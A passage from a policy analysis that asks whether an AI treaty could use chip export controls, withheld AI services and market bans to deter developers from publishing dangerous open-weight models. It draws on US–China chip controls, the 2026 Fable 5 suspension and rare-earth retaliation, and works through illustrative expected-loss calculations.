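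An AI treaty would be more likely than the Montreal Protocol to lead to a trade dispute, because the trade at stake is far more valuable. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO could not review national security matters. But losing a case carries little practical risk, because the Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear new appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved. The parties may worry more about retaliation from other countries than about a legal ruling.

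### What governments have agreed so far

As of December 2026, governments had not agreed to limit open-weight release, and some of their statements encouraged it. In July 2026, ministers from all 21 members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), including China and the United States, backed open-source AI with "strong security assurance". In The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026), the analyst Wei Sun suggests that this phrase allows hesitant governments to test and verify open models before using them. The phrase doesn't identify any model that a developer should keep private.

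China has offered its own forum, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Li warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and emphasized sharing it with developing countries. A body with that purpose would be an awkward place to negotiate limits on free models, but it might attract countries that would distrust a US-run group.

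China's draft rules requiring approval to export the weights of leading models could matter more. A treaty that limited publication would need some kind of approval system in each country, and China would already have one if the government adopted these rules. Officials could still approve every release, though, and they might refuse some to keep valuable technology at home rather than to protect other countries.

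The American-led declaration of November 2026 commits its signatories to work together against theft and smuggling, and a developer that publishes its own model does neither. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the signatories promised to protect technology whose "theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors" would give those actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. The group's membership could still help a future treaty. South Korea is a major producer of memory chips, and if the Netherlands signs as expected, the group will also include the home of ASML. The newspaper warns that China could respond to the declaration by again restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many advanced industries need, and an outsider might respond to a treaty in a similar way.

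The United States and China have talked directly about AI, but mostly about emergencies. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the main result of their September summit. According to VOA, a planned system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents was still not working by mid-November, and contact depended largely on senior officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI. Shared tests could eventually help the two governments agree on which models are too dangerous to publish.

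Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

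EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain the technology. Most proposals for an AI club assume that the United States would lead it and that China might stay outside, but if Trump's position holds, the United States could be the first holdout.

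## How much leverage do chips and AI services give?

The parties to an AI treaty could cut a non-party off from AI chips, hosted models and rented computing power. The harm to the non-party would depend on how much of these it still gets from the parties and how soon it could replace them. China would be the hardest country to pressure this way, because its developers publish most of the best open-weight models and its government has spent years trying to replace foreign chips.

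### Who controls each step of chipmaking

Engineers design an AI chip with specialized software. A factory then builds it in layers on a silicon wafer, using lithography machines that print each layer's pattern with light. A packaging plant mounts the finished processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data quickly.

| Step | Main suppliers | Chinese substitutes |
|---|---|---|
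| Design | Nvidia (United States) designs the vast majority of AI chips; three companies supply most of the design software | Huawei and several smaller companies design AI chips, but these are slower than Nvidia's best |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) makes every machine that prints the finest patterns | A prototype that had not made working chips by late 2025 |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips | SMIC makes chips several years behind TSMC's |
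| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) and Micron (United States) make nearly all high-bandwidth memory | CXMT and Huawei are developing their own versions |
| Packaging | TSMC packages most leading AI chips | Several companies do similar work |

China has made the most progress in design and packaging. Huawei compensates for its slower chips by connecting more of them. In April 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis compared one of Huawei's systems with one of Nvidia's. Huawei's joined 384 chips, each capable of about 0.78 quadrillion operations a second, for a total of 300 quadrillion. Nvidia's joined 72 chips at 2.5 quadrillion each, for a total of 180 quadrillion. Huawei's system was about 1.7 times as fast, but it needed more than five times as many chips and nearly four times as much electricity.

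Making that many chips is difficult. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses ASML's older machines and prints the finest patterns in several passes, each of which can introduce defects. If each pass spoiled 1% of the chips, about 90% would survive ten layers printed in one pass each (0.99¹⁰), but only 67% would survive if each layer took four passes (0.99⁴⁰).

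Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Memory may be an even tighter limit, since the United States banned exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. A country can't finish more AI chips than the scarcest component allows. If it has processors for 800,000 chips, memory for 300,000 and packaging for a million, it can finish only 300,000, even if it doubles its output of processors.

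The parties would therefore need to control only one step that the holdout couldn't replace. For memory, they would need both South Korea and the United States.

Even a complete cut-off would work slowly, because the holdout's existing chips would keep running. If a country's chips last five years and it normally replaces a fifth of them each year, it would still have 80% of its computing power after a year without new supplies. It would fall behind mainly because other countries kept building. If the parties doubled their computing power in that year, the holdout's computing power would fall by 60% relative to theirs.

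### The record of American chip controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times since. The estimates given earlier suggest that by March 2025 the United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China. The controls can explain only part of that gap, because American companies also spend far more on data centres.

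Some of the better evidence comes from the people affected by the controls. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of the controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but some critics of the controls also accept that they have had an effect. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concedes that the controls seem to limit Chinese companies' computing power. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* says that they still impose meaningful costs and delays in chipmaking equipment.

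Smuggling has weakened the controls, though nobody knows by how much. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which is only about 5,300 chips at an assumed $30,000 each.

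Chatham House notes allegations that smugglers have used Malaysia and Singapore as grey markets. A treaty could reduce smuggling by obliging such countries to police their own exports, just as countries that joined the Montreal Protocol stopped supplying CFCs to non-parties. But AI chips are small and valuable, so even a few careless parties could supply a determined holdout.

In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful but older AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the Commerce Department formally changed its policy from presuming it would refuse such exports to considering each application separately, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Sales to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, buyers had to pass checks, and an independent US laboratory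 had to test the chips. The US government also charged a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the country.

China's government then became the main obstacle. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that the number of licensed buyers was growing but deliveries were negligible. The first approved deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. Each company reportedly had US permission to buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

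By November, several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and Reuters reported that around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. In the previous quarter, it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family there.

The reported numbers are hard to reconcile because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Nvidia may not have counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the report may have overstated their number. Either way, far fewer chips entered mainland China than US policy allowed.

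Chinese companies can also use American chips remotely, though the November 2026 rules mentioned earlier now limit this.

### Do controls slow rivals or speed up substitutes?

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that chip controls backfired. They say China's AI gap narrowed during three years of tightening, possibly because the controls pushed Chinese companies to build a cheaper, self-sufficient alternative and give it away. On OpenRouter, which routes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Just Security reports that Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over a year.

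Chatham House also emphasizes that Chinese companies adapt to restrictions. DeepSeek made its models cheaper by managing memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data generated by other software. Huawei released an advanced phone in 2023 despite American restrictions on 5G technology.

But popularity is a poor measure of whether controls slowed development. A cheap model can win many users without being the most capable, and OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily. The controls may also have slowed development even if the gap narrowed. If it shrank from twelve months to six with the controls, it might have shrunk to two without them.

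Some of China's success may also have depended on American chips. According to CEPA, a policy research centre, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleges that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 partly on Nvidia chips that the United States had tried to keep out of China. If so, the controls did not keep all of these chips out, but one of China's best developers still preferred foreign chips to domestic ones.

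Both readings may be right, but about different periods. Suppose a cut-off does 10 units of harm to a country in the first year, and the country's own chips then improve enough to reduce the harm by 2 units each year. Over five years, the harm totals 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 30. By the sixth year it would be zero, so a cut-off would no longer work as a threat under a treaty that took effect then. A government can use chip controls to delay a rival now, or it can save the threat to influence the rival's conduct later, but it may not be able to do both.

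This example assumes that foreign chips don't improve, but they do, so China can catch up only by improving its chips faster. The H200 is already two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, as The Straits Times reports in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. If American and Chinese chips improve at the same pace, a cut-off could do China as much harm later as it would now.

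China's refusal to import many H200s shows that its government is willing to give up some computing power for independence. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the H200 was better than any domestic chip Chinese companies could buy. We can't infer from this refusal whether China would also turn down Nvidia's newest chips, because the United States has never offered them.

### Why the chip controls are not a test of the treaty model

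American chip controls mainly deny access to chips, unlike the Montreal Protocol's conditional trade bans, which a country could end by changing its conduct. None of the reported conditions for exporting H200s concerned open-weight release. A Chinese developer would not have gained any chips by keeping a dangerous model private, so a decision to publish one is little evidence of how it would respond to a conditional offer.

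Denying a country chips now can make a later treaty less effective. Suppose full access to foreign chips is worth 10 a year to a country, and publishing its best model is worth 6. If the country has full access, threatening to cut it off should be enough to prevent publication. But if existing controls have already taken away 8, the country has only 2 left to lose, so it would publish.

The parties could recover this leverage by offering to lift the existing controls. The country would then get 10 from chips if it didn't publish, or 6 from publishing if it did. But relief loses value as domestic substitutes improve. Once full access to foreign chips is worth only 5 more than using domestic ones, even a credible promise of complete relief is too small to outweigh the 6 from publishing.

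The Chinese government would also have to believe the promise. Chatham House criticizes the Trump administration's changes of direction on chip exports, and any Chinese government would have noticed them too. If it expected the United States to reimpose the controls a year later, it would value the offer at only one year of access. It might also worry that its companies would depend on American chips again and be more vulnerable to the next round of controls.

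American officials would also have to loosen controls that they introduced partly because advanced chips could help China's military. A Chinese promise not to publish certain models wouldn't remove that concern. The treaty might therefore offer only part of what the controls now withhold, such as older chips or computing power that inspectors could monitor.

Chinese companies and their government also want different things. Several companies bought H200s, while the government limited how many could enter the country. A treaty could make each company's access to chips depend on its conduct, but the offer would have little effect if the government wouldn't let the company import them.

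### Nineteen days without Fable

The clearest example of how fast a government can cut off an AI service comes from the United States. On 9 June 2026, the American developer Anthropic released Fable 5. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but had more safeguards against misuse. Only vetted partners could use Mythos 5.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied both inside the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented because it covered both AI models and access to them.

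Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone the same day. The government allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Users began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after it went offline.

The government was concerned about a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that it had come from Amazon. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

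No supplier could have recalled delivered chips this quickly. But the shutdown was much broader than necessary. A treaty could avoid this by requiring providers to block particular countries or companies instead of nationalities. Some customers would still get access by hiding their location or using an intermediary.

After the June shutdown, customers could still use other models. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report, new sessions switched to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. Customers could also use models from other American developers. If every party to a treaty cut off a country at once, its users would lose all of these too, so a joint ban would hurt them more than the June shutdown did.

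Chinese users would lose much less if American AI services were withdrawn. OpenAI began blocking access from China to its programming interface in July 2024, and Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. Some Chinese users get around such restrictions, but treaty members can't threaten to withdraw official access that those users don't have. The threat would be much stronger against a country whose companies and public services openly relied on American models.

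### What the shutdown cost the supplier

Nobody has published a full estimate of Anthropic's losses. Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch* reports that customers who had upgraded since the release could cancel for a partial refund. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It thought investors would need to know that the government could switch off the company's main product at short notice.

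Anthropic later gave investors a similar warning in its share prospectus, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. It said that the government could impose such restrictions again and that this could seriously harm the company's reputation. Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show how large or likely the harm would be.

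Rivals also tried to profit from the shutdown. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone could download it and run it anywhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat this release and others in Brazil and Japan as responses to the American order. But developers can't train a leading model overnight, so Z.ai could at most have changed the release's timing and advertising in response.

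The end of the dispute resembled a conditional restriction. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to future models and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating weaknesses in safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout* adds that the company made Fable block more cybersecurity questions.

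But the government didn't set out these terms beforehand, and its letter gave no specific details of the danger. A threat can deter conduct only if the target knows in advance what conduct will trigger it. CyberScoop reports that after the government lifted the order, Christopher Padilla, a former US export official, warned of the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic also had little choice but to negotiate because it operates under American law, whereas a foreign developer could turn to other suppliers.

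The legal basis was uncertain too. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the government's authority plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. Under American rules, giving a foreigner inside the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export, but only if the access reveals the technology itself. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights or code. The Commerce Department had also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

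The department could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on huge numbers of its answers. However, the rules don't treat a merely possible disclosure as an export. At least one company sued over the order on 23 June. Governments that wanted to restrict hosted services under a treaty would be wise to pass laws that clearly allowed it, or their own companies could challenge the ban in court.

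### How far behind the alternatives are

A country that loses access to the best closed models can still use the best open-weight ones, so its loss is limited to the gap between them. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind on average across a range of tests. The July 2026 UK estimate above was four to seven months for cyber capabilities. The two estimates cover different skills, so they don't show that the gap has grown.

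A lag of a few months can still matter when models improve quickly. Suppose the length of task that the best closed models can complete doubles every four months, and open models are g months behind. Closed models can then complete tasks 2^(g/4) times as long as open models can, which is twice as long for a four-month gap and about 3.4 times as long for a seven-month gap. That difference might cost a software company a lot of money, while a school that uses a model to summarize documents might not notice it.

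A country that builds its own leading models may lose less from a ban on hosted models, because its developers can use models they haven't published or have kept for their own customers. The countries with the least to lose are therefore often the ones most able to publish a dangerous model.

Every new open-weight release also improves the alternatives for all the other countries outside the treaty. If one holdout publishes a model as good as the parties' best, the parties' threat to withhold their hosted models loses most of its force everywhere. Any number of countries can use a published model, whereas a non-party to the Montreal Protocol could supply only as many CFCs as its factories made.

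A non-party that downloads an open-weight model still needs computers to run it. A large model may require a server full of AI chips, and serving millions of people requires many more. The parties would therefore have more leverage if they withheld chips and services together, since a country with few chips couldn't easily replace a hosted model by running its own. It could still rent computing power from another non-party, so withholding both would work best if every large supplier joined the treaty.

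### Retaliation with rare earths

China can respond to a cut-off by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical metals, as it has done repeatedly during disputes with the United States. It refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Manufacturers use these metals in strong magnets for cars, aircraft, electronics and chipmaking machines.

| Date | American measure | Chinese response | What followed |
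|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Wider controls on memory and chipmaking equipment | A ban on exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony, announced the next day | China suspended the ban in November 2025 |
| April 2025 | Steep new tariffs | Export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | Shortages, then a truce |
| September–October 2025 | Controls extended to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign products containing them | Both sides suspended these measures for a year |
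| November 2026 | Limits on data centres that serve Chinese customers | A promise of unspecified countermeasures | |

The April 2025 licences reduced China's magnet exports within weeks, and exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford shut a car factory in Chicago for a week and Suzuki stopped making one of its models in Japan, though neither company had anything to do with the chip controls.

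In late May 2025, during the dispute, the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restrictions in early July, after a deal in which China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. The software restrictions were closer to a conditional measure than the chip controls were, and each side could soon see whether the other was keeping its promise.

Rare-earth controls can hurt manufacturers faster than chip controls hurt AI developers. A car company may have only weeks of magnets in stock and can't finish a car without them, while a data centre can keep using its old chips for years. If China and the parties imposed these controls on each other at the same time, the parties might face pressure to give in first.

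This leverage may also decline with use. After China disrupted rare-earth supplies to Japan in 2010, Japan financed a producer in Australia and built up stocks, and its dependence on China fell from about 90% to about 60%. In July 2025, the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and the heavier rare earths are particularly hard to replace.

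Few other potential AI holdouts could retaliate this strongly. A small country that depended on foreign chips might have no comparable export, so the parties could threaten it with much less risk to themselves. In the earlier model, retaliation can make a treaty unstable even when all countries are identical. In the AI case, the danger comes mainly from one country, whose participation also matters most.

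### Costs to allies and suppliers

The countries and companies that supply the chips would bear much of the cost of withholding them. More than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 were to China. Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories there and need American permission to keep sending them some equipment. If a treaty banned these sales, the Netherlands and South Korea would give up far more trade than parties with no chip industry.

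When the United States restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025, the company recorded a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November 2026 rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

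Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for Nvidia's chips. If that is right, a threat to withhold chips is more believable during a shortage and costs less to carry out, because the supplier can sell them to someone else. In a slump, the supplier would have unsold chips and a stronger reason to lobby against the ban.

An ally can also become a target of retaliation. In September 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company in the Netherlands. In early October, China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in China, which packaged most of the company's chips. The chips were simple and cheap, but carmakers needed them, and Honda had to cut production in North America. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

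Allies have reason to worry about American restrictions as well. The June order against Anthropic cut off British customers along with everyone else, and the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded by raising technological sovereignty. CEPA warns that the United States now tests new models against standards its allies cannot see and that it could change at will. Chatham House says the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan struggle to plan around inconsistent American policy, and recommends that US-aligned countries avoid relying on AI systems they don't control.

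If allies follow that advice, they will buy or build alternatives to American chips and models. A holdout may later be able to get some of them. A treaty that published its conditions and required a joint decision to impose a ban might reassure allies, because no single government could use it to cut them off.

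## Would the threat of lost trade deter an open release?

A developer that could publish a restricted model would weigh its gain from the release against what it expects to lose if the parties to an AI treaty then cut off trade. The threat should deter it if

probability of imposition × yearly loss × years × share of the loss that cannot be replaced > gain from release.

The yearly loss is the value of the chips and AI services that the parties would withhold. The share that cannot be replaced accounts for substitutes, such as domestic chips or computing power rented from another non-party. The table gives two examples with invented numbers.

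| | Weak threat | Strong threat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of imposition | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Yearly loss | 8 | 8 |
| Years | 2 | 5 |
| Share that cannot be replaced | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Expected loss | 4 | 28.8 |
| Gain from release | 10 | 10 |
| Result | The developer publishes | The developer holds back |

The strong and weak threats differ in the probability of a ban, the number of years it would last, and the share of lost trade that could not be replaced. Raising only one of these in the weak threat to its level in the strong one would not make the expected loss exceed the gain from release. The expected loss would be 7.2 with the higher probability, 6.4 with the higher share, and 10, equal to the gain, with a five-year ban.

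The threat's deterrent effect depends on how much publishing raises the probability of a ban. Suppose the developer facing the strong threat believes it has a 0.7 chance of losing its trade over some other dispute even if it keeps the model private. Publishing adds only 0.2 to that probability, so the added expected loss is 0.2 × 8 × 5 × 0.8 = 6.4. The developer publishes, even though it sees a 0.9 chance of a ban.

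A company that is short of money may also care less about losses several years away. If it gives each year's loss half the weight of the previous year's, losing 8 a year for five years counts as 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 15.5 instead of 40. The strong threat is then worth about 11, barely more than the gain.

### When the damage can't be undone

A non-party that made CFCs one year could stop the next, and the parties could then lift their trade ban. The ban also helped the parties while it lasted, by limiting leakage. Publishing a model is a single act, and the developer loses control of the weights once they are public, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The parties can still punish the developer, but each further year of punishment costs the parties sales and may prolong retaliation, while the weights stay public.

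The developer can foresee this. If it expects the parties to end the ban after a year, the strong threat shrinks to 0.9 × 8 × 1 × 0.8 = 5.76 and no longer deters it. Barrett's objection that governments can renegotiate their threats is especially serious here, because the parties want a long ban to seem certain before the release but would want to regain their lost customers once it has happened.

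The possibility of another release gives the parties a reason to continue the ban. Suppose the ban costs them 2 a year, another release would cost them 20, and each year of the ban lowers the chance of that release by 15 percentage points. The ban then saves them an expected 3 a year, which is more than it costs. It might make other developers more cautious, and it would leave the first developer with fewer chips to train a successor.

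Withholding hosted models could also slow development of the successor, because developers can train a model on the answers of a more capable one, a technique called distillation. A person familiar with the Chinese developer Z.AI partly blames American safeguards against distillation for delays to Z.AI's next flagship model, according to the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

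The parties would also need to deter a developer already under a trade ban from publishing its next model. If the ban's length is fixed, a second release brings no further penalty. The treaty could lengthen the ban with each release and shorten it for a developer that accepted inspection. It could also require a joint vote to end a ban early, so that no party could quietly resume sales when its chip companies complained.

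### One failure among several developers

Suppose ten developers could each publish a restricted model, and the threat of lost trade deters each of them independently with probability 0.95. The chance that none publishes is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With three developers, the chance is 0.95³, or about 86%.

| Developers able to publish | No release if each is 95% likely to hold back | No release if each is 99% likely to hold back |
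|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |

For a 95% chance that none of ten developers releases a model openly, each would have to be about 99.5% likely to hold back. Each new generation of models repeats the risk. If three developers decide separately about each of two generations, and each is 95% likely to hold back each time, the chance of no release is 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

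The ozone treaty could tolerate far more failure than an agreement against open release could. If a country that made 1% of the world's CFCs stayed out and everyone else complied, the treaty would still cover 99% of production. If ten equally large producers each had a 5% chance of staying out, the treaty would cover 95% of production on average. But if ten AI developers each had an independent 5% chance of openly releasing a model, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would do so, and anyone in the world could then download it.

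Real developers don't decide independently. If several need the same government's approval to publish, the number of separate risks is closer to the number of governments than the number of developers. But restraint by some developers can also increase what others gain from release, because the only developer willing to publish would attract all the users who want a model they can run themselves.

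### Why developers give models away

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a game in which a profit-seeking developer chooses how open to make a general-purpose model, on a scale from 0 to 1. A specialist company then adapts the model for a particular use, and revenue rises with the adapted model's performance.

Openness makes adaptation cheaper and moves the cost of running the model from the developer to its users. But the developer gives up income from paid access and gets a reputational benefit instead. It also has to document the model and manage the risks of release, which costs more for a stronger model. Without any regulation, the developer's payoff is

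[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω),

where ω is openness, α₀ and α₁ are performance before and after adaptation, δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε is the reputational benefit and c is the cost of hosting.

In the paper, the two companies bargain over δ, but here we fix it at 0.5 and set ε = 0.5 and c = 0.1. The specialist then improves a fully open model by 0.45 and barely improves one that is almost closed.

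| Performance before adaptation | Developer's payoff, fully open | Developer's payoff, almost closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.175 | (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.5 × 2.45 − 2 = −0.775 | (0.5 − 0.1) × 2 = 0.8 |

The developer of the weak model wants help from others, while the developer of the strong model can already sell access to it. Qiu and colleagues likewise find that developers tend to keep strong models closed and often partially release weaker ones.

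They study rules that favour openness, so their penalty falls on closed models. A treaty against open release would instead penalize publishing. In the example, the developer of the weak model gains 0.135 by publishing, so a larger penalty would deter it. The developer of the strong model would need no penalty.

A treaty could have more to do than the game implies, because some developers publish models close to the frontier. The game implies that developers would keep the most dangerous models closed anyway, but it has only one developer, and its equations leave out what a challenger gains by taking users from established rivals. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing their models but gained trust, brand recognition and users around the world. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the strategy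 as giving the weights away and selling the products and services around them.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, may also have wanted publicity before selling shares, and releasing the model for free got developers everywhere talking about it. According to Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*, the company was preparing in July 2026 to list in Hong Kong and planned a final funding round at a reported valuation of about $50 billion.

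Cutting off chips could even strengthen a developer's case for publishing its model's weights. A developer without enough chips to serve its customers could publish the weights and let them run the model on their own computers. Users in other countries could still run it too.

### Who pays when a company publishes

A treaty binds states, but the publisher would usually be a company. Suppose a release is worth 10 to a company. If the parties respond by banning chip sales to its country, the company loses 6 and other businesses there lose 60. The company still gains 4 by publishing, because the other businesses bear the loss of 60. Its government would prefer that the company not publish, so the threat works only if the government is able and willing to stop the company.

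The parties could instead ban sales to the company alone, which would spare the other businesses but be easier to evade. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* cites a report that Moonshot has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. A ban that named only Moonshot would achieve little unless Alibaba also stopped supplying it.

The wording of a ban can also matter. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases because it lacked a provision for foreign-made chips. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that other American rules already cover advanced chips wherever they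 are made, and that the listing makes licences harder to get.

China's government is acquiring the means to restrain its developers. It was reportedly discussing limits on sending weights abroad with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.AI) as early as July, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. On 16 October it published draft export controls and immediately began requiring companies to register covered exports, although the rules were not yet final. ChinaTalk could find no earlier revision of the export list that introduced such a system. Companies must register before licensing a covered technology abroad, among other cases, but what counts as exporting a model is less clear than what counts as exporting a metal ingot.

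The Chinese government may not want to stop open releases. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai in July to "encourage open-source". The draft rules exempt open-source technology that is already public and promise procedures such as automatic licensing for other open-source exports (*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, The Straits Times). Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing has not yet shut off the flow of models but is showing that it can.

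But the commerce ministry also justified the rules by citing the danger that criminals or other non-state groups could use advanced AI to attack infrastructure and government systems. If Chinese officials believe this, they already have their own reason to keep some models private, and a trade threat would only need to supply the rest of the incentive.

If the United States were the holdout, the threat of trade penalties might not prevent an open release. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether the Constitution protects model weights as speech. If courts decided that it does, a president who wanted to avoid the penalties might still be unable to stop a company from publishing. The government might also not want to stop it. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would send users around the world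 to Chinese models without slowing China's progress.

### Banning a model that is already public

Parties could also ban the published model, and products built on it, from their markets. The tech editor of Semafor, in *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, objects that governments "can’t stop software at the border" and should strengthen their defences instead. The objection largely holds for individuals, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can pass them on, and an import rule is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

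Businesses are easier to regulate because most want a reliable supplier, such as Amazon's cloud service, which offers Z.AI's models. A government could forbid cloud companies to host a restricted model and make sites such as Hugging Face liable if they knowingly distributed it. The government would then need to watch a few large companies instead of every user.

Such a ban could help deter a release by reducing the developer's gain from it. Suppose 7 of the developer's gain of 10 comes from business in the parties' markets. If the developer is certain to lose all of that business, its gain falls to 3, and even the weak threat of 4 would deter it. If it expects only a 50% chance of the ban, its expected gain is 6.5, and the weak threat would still not deter it.

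A market ban may also be easier to maintain than a ban on chip exports, because some companies in the member states would profit from it. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* says that OpenAI and Anthropic face price pressure from cheaper Chinese models, and cites a New York Times report that both were privately lobbying for restrictions. Their commercial interest would make the threat more believable, but other governments might reasonably suspect protectionism.

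Products built on a published model would be harder to find. Cursor, an American coding tool, used a version of Kimi to build its Composer 2 model. Alibaba's Qwen models form the base of roughly 40% of new adapted models on Hugging Face, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. An inspector with access to the weights might recognize an adapted copy, but a customer who sees only the answers probably couldn't. If a company had instead trained its own model on the restricted model's answers, there would be no copied weights to find. A similar difficulty led the Montreal parties in 1993 to give up on restricting products made with CFCs.

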